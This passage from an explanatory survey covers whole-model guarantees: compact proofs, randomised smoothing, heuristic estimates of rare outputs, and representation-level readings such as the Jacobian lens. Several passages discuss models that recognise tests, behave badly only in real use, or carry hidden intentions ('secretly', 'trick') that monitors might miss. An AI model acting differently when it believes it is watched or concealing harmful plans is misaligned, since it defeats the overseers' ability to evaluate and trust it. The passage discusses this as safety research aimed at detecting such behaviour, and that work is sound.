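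The number of possible choices also grows quickly. There are about 1.4 × 10^18 ways to choose ten queries from the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network. An integer-programming solver may rule out most of them without checking them individually, as verifiers do with activation patterns. But finding the highest Q means maximising the result of a minimisation, which is harder than an ordinary integer program of the same size. So choosing the best constraints can still take exponential time, even though Khalfin's method doesn't list linear regions.

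## Guarantees and explanations for the whole model

A robustness proof covers a small set of inputs, and an explanation of a neuron or a linear region covers one part of a network. Four other approaches address the behaviour of a whole model. They avoid the computation that exact verification requires, but each gives less certain or less precise results.

| Approach | Result | How the cost grows | What it gives up |
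|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | A proven minimum for a model's accuracy | Exponentially with input length, or much more slowly if researchers understand the mechanism | Tightness, because the minimum may be far below the true accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | A distance within which an averaged classifier keeps its answer | In proportion to the cost of running the network once | A guarantee for the original network, and a small chance of error |
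| Heuristic arguments | An estimate of an average or a probability | As a power of the width for random networks, unknown for trained ones | Any limit on how wrong the estimate can be |
| Representation-level analysis | A reading of the concepts a model is using, and a way to change them | Roughly as the cost of running the model on a sample of prompts | Any guarantee about new inputs |

### Compact proofs

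The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding the model can shorten this proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head, 32-dimensional vectors and no ReLU or GELU neurons. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

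The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations per model. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64, and the researchers could feasibly run the proof only for sequences of up to four numbers.

To find a shorter proof, they first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the sequence (5, 20, 10, 21), the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets almost all the rest, so 21 clearly wins. In (20, 20, 20, 21), the 21 gets only 53%. We estimate from the average strength of the copying that 21 then leads by only about 1.5 points in the output scores. The path that bypasses the attention head adds scores with a typical size of 2.5, which could change the answer, so a proof has to account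 for it.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof can skip most sequences. To cover (7, 13, 50, 20), it only needs to check sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most three distinct numbers, such as (7, 7, 50, 20) and (13, 13, 50, 20). This cuts the work to about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer, and still proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism but prove a much lower accuracy.

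| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof based on the full mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplified bypass path, careful error bound | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Simplified bypass path, crude error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

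The averaging step corrects an error like the one in the triangle relaxation. Suppose two parts of a score depend on the same number y. The first part is 5 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and the second is about 0 when y = 0 and about 5 when y = 1. Their sum is always about 5, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. The averaging step moves the second part's average for each y into the first part before the minimums are taken, which raises the bound to about 5.

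The proofs bound the model's average accuracy. A lower bound of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 sequences, although the true number of errors averages about 13,000. The proof also allows the errors to fall on the inputs that matter most.

The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size in the 95.3% proof and with its square in the shorter proofs. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the cube is about 1.3 × 10^14 and the square is 2.5 billion. But these proofs rely on the model having one attention layer, so these figures only roughly indicate how much computation larger models would need.

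The proven accuracy also helps judge the explanation. The shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, and they gave tighter bounds for models that fitted this assumption more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival explanations in this way for networks trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, and the bound was close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

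The main obstacle to handling larger models is probably the small errors that every explanation leaves. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention scores, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. This made the accuracy bound trivial.

Suppose a model has 100 error terms, each either 1 or −1. Their sum can reach 100, but if the signs are random it is typically about 10. A proof must allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors never all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they don't, so the problem could get worse as models add layers.

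*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour, and uses a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous set of inputs. On vision models, its circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. Because the method relies on existing verifiers, it has the same limits on network size.

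### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids accumulating errors by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f, and the certificate applies to g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x.

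Suppose there are two classes, and f returns class A with probability p > 1/2 when we add noise to x. An attacker then moves x by a vector δ of Euclidean length r. We know only p, so we need the lowest probability of A that any f with this p could have after the move.

Moving the noise makes some points more likely and others less. For a point x', the ratio of the new density to the old is

exp((δ·(x' − x) − r²/2)/σ²),

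which depends only on how far x' lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore assigns class A to the points that lose the most probability, which are those on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that side to have probability p before the move, the boundary must be at a distance of σ·Φ^(−1)(p) from x, where Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ. After the move, the distance is shorter by r, and the probability of A is

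Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as r is less than

R = σ·Φ^(−1)(p).

With more than two classes, if the runner-up has probability at most q, the certified radius R is σ·(Φ^(−1)(p) − Φ^(−1)(q))/2. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

We can apply this to the two-neuron network, where an output of at most 1 counts as low. At the input (0.2, 0.1) with σ = 0.25, numerical integration gives a probability of 0.878 that the noisy output is low. Since Φ^(−1)(0.878) is about 1.165, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.165, or about 0.29. The original classifier is robust up to a distance of exactly 0.3, where x1 reaches 0.5. The two radii are close because most of the boundary near this input is flat.

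For a large network, we have to estimate p by sampling. If 878 of 1,000 samples are low, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.842, which reduces the radius to 0.25. With 100,000 samples in the same proportion, the radius is 0.29 again. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 8σ would take around 10^16 samples.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50 that they trained on noisy images.

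| Radius | σ | Accuracy of g | Accuracy certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the classifier less accurate. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full brightness range of 255, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

These figures use Euclidean distance, so we can't compare them directly with proofs for boxes. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 1/255 gives a change of length 1.52, which a certificate of radius 0.5 doesn't cover. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a security system. Its certificate of radius 0.05 covers changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, while the attacks of interest change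 features by 0.05. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes a series of negative results about smoothing.

The method's great advantage is that its running time doesn't depend on the number of linear regions or unstable neurons. With 100,000 samples, a certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network, whatever its architecture. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one GPU. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images. Ordinary predictions also need sampling but take less time. With 100 samples, g took 0.15 seconds per image and returned no answer for 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 samples.

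Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so we should expect no more than about ten false ones among 10,000. For many uses, a bigger problem is that the certificates don't apply to f, so a company that certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee.

Recent methods reduce the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the results and calibrates its predictions once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It measures changes by the sum of their absolute sizes. At a radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method it lists. Such a large jump needs independent checking, because a linear approximation can be poor far from the original input, and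 the certificate holds for the real network only if it accounts for the approximation error.

### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating the parts of a calculation as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 100 error terms, it gives a typical total of 10 instead of a maximum of 100. If someone then discovers that 50 of the errors always have the same sign, the estimate rises to about 50. New information like this can't invalidate a proof, but a heuristic argument can give a useful answer when the best provable bound is too loose to be useful.

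The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that leads this research, has said it aims to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It hopes to explain a model well enough to predict its behaviour without running it.

The two-neuron network shows how such an estimate can go wrong. If we pick an input at random from the full square, z1 exceeds 1 with probability 1/8, and so does z2. Assuming independence, we estimate that both exceed 1 with probability 1/64. The true probability is zero, because both can exceed 1 only if x1 is greater than 1, and x1 is at most 1 in the square. Checking for correlation wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 have zero correlation.

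#### Estimating rare outputs

ARC's main test problem is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in testing. Such outputs can matter if people use a model many more times than its developers tested it, or if an attacker looks for the inputs that cause them. A model might also behave well in tests and badly only when it detects that it is in real use.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts of eight kinds and chose next-token predictions with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to 2^16 (about 65,000) runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually estimate zero. They ran the model 2^32 times to get reference values. An event with probability 10^−9 occurs only about four times in that many runs,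 so the reference values for the rarest outputs are imprecise.

They compared two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling looks for prompts that make the output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. For example, if an output occurs only after a word with probability one in a million, we can use that word in half of the samples and count each occurrence as 0.000002. The average is then one in a million, as it should be.
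- Activation extrapolation studies the model's internal values on ordinary prompts. The better version splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 real samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find an input that causes the output, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

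*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and returns zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate their probability, because uncorrelated parts of an activation may still depend on each other. The paper's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with probability 10^−8 could consist of four steps that each have a 1% chance once the previous one has occurred.

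These experiments are still far from the harmful behaviour that motivates them. Wu and Hilton note that they chose each prompt token independently and that the target was always a single token, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably involve long replies or a series of actions.

#### Predicting a network's average without running it

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a fully connected network directly from its weights. They track cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. In the two-neuron network, the covariance of the pre-activations is zero, but a fourth-order cumulant is −4/15,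 a sign of the dependence that the estimate of 1/64 missed.

The method uses an exact formula to calculate how a linear layer changes the cumulants. For an activation function, it uses a polynomial approximation suited to each neuron's mean and variance. It repeats these steps for each layer and drops the cumulants above a chosen order K. In wide networks, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width therefore reduces this error by a factor of eight, and the number of operations in the most efficient version grows with the cube of the width.

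On random ReLU networks of width 256, this version was about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with the same computation for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate for four. With eight layers and K = 4, it was less accurate than sampling. The comparison measures computation in arithmetic operations, and the current software is slower than those counts suggest.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. For probabilities near 2 in a million, the method's typical error was under 30% with a budget equal to about 5,700 samples, while sampling with that budget is less accurate than guessing zero.

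All these networks had random weights. Training gives the weights structure, and Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks would need information about how training produced that structure. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

ARC conjectures that analysing a network can always match or beat sampling, given information about how the network's parameters came about. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, calls this the matching sampling principle. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them in neural networks is practical. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious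 goals in time at about 10%, and thinks failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months. The evidence so far supports the approach for wide, shallow, random networks, which are very different from trained language models.

### Representation-level analysis

Representation-level analysis looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept, without first explaining each neuron. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced that term for a top-down approach inspired by cognitive neuroscience, and applied the approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into reading a representation and using it to control the model.

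Researchers often start with pairs of contrasting prompts. Suppose two neurons have average activations of (3, 2) on prompts that ask for honest answers and (1, 3) on prompts that ask for lies. The difference gives the direction (2, −1). We read a new activation h by computing h·(2, −1), and we push the model towards honesty by adding a multiple of (2, −1) to h. Finding this direction takes little more than running the model on the prompts. But the direction captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, which may include their tone or length as well as honesty.

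#### The Jacobian lens

The most ambitious recent example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July. Gurnee and colleagues look for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an intermediate layer would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

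A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the two-neuron network, the slopes with respect to (x1, x2) are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) in the four triangles. The triangles have equal areas, so the average is (1, 0). On average, the output rises with x1 and doesn't change with x2, although x2 affects it in two of the triangles. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians because they want a model's general tendency to express a concept, rather than the concept's role in one context. The lens may therefore miss effects that occur only in particular contexts.

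For each layer, the lens is one matrix J. To read an activation h, we multiply it by J, normalise the result, and multiply that by the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores. The highest-scoring words describe the activation. Computing J takes roughly one backward pass per coordinate for each prompt. For a model with 768 coordinates, like GPT-2 small, that is about 768,000 passes over 1,000 prompts. Each reading after that takes very little compute.

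The lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions, with positive weights. The directions resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that each one is already labeled with a token.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The suppression result is better evidence than a plausible list of words because it shows that the representations affect what the model can do.

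The findings most relevant to safety come from tests for bad behaviour. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a test, which suggests that the model recognised the test. Removing those representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". This result is encouraging, but such words are easier to notice when researchers already know what the model was trained to do.

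A training experiment gives further support. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations reversed most of the improvement. The researchers had predicted this effect from their theory.

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, which, in one theory of the human brain, makes some information available for speech and reasoning. It takes no position on whether models have experiences, and describes the match with the brain's architecture as only partial. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work and say that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model,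 but most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### The whole system or its parts

One reason to start with the whole system is that people care about properties of the model's behaviour, such as honesty, that may not belong to any single neuron. Explaining neurons one by one has also worked poorly so far, even when each neuron is described as a mixture of concepts, as in Oikarinen and Weng's work. Representation-level methods don't require explanations of individual neurons, and they already work on models that people use.

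Such findings carry no guarantee, since a pattern that holds on 1,000 prompts may fail on the next one. In its basic form, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. A model could therefore plan something harmful without any warning word appearing in the readings.

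However, this objection also applies to most work on individual neurons and circuits, since a neuron's name has no more of a guarantee than a direction's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

A linear program could add a limited guarantee. Before normalisation, the lens's score for a word is a linear function of the activation, so we could use that score as the objective and bound it over a set of inputs, as verifiers do for a neuron. For a large language model, today's relaxations would probably give a bound too loose to use. Even a tight bound on the score for "trick" would not prove that the model can't deceive anyone.

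Compact proofs come closest to providing both a guarantee and an explanation, because a better explanation of the whole model gives a better guarantee. So far they work only on very small models. For large ones, representation-level readings are more useful for flagging a possible problem than for ruling one out. If the word "secretly" appears in a reading while a model writes code, someone can inspect the code, and a false alarm wastes only time. The code still needs the usual checks even if no such word appears.
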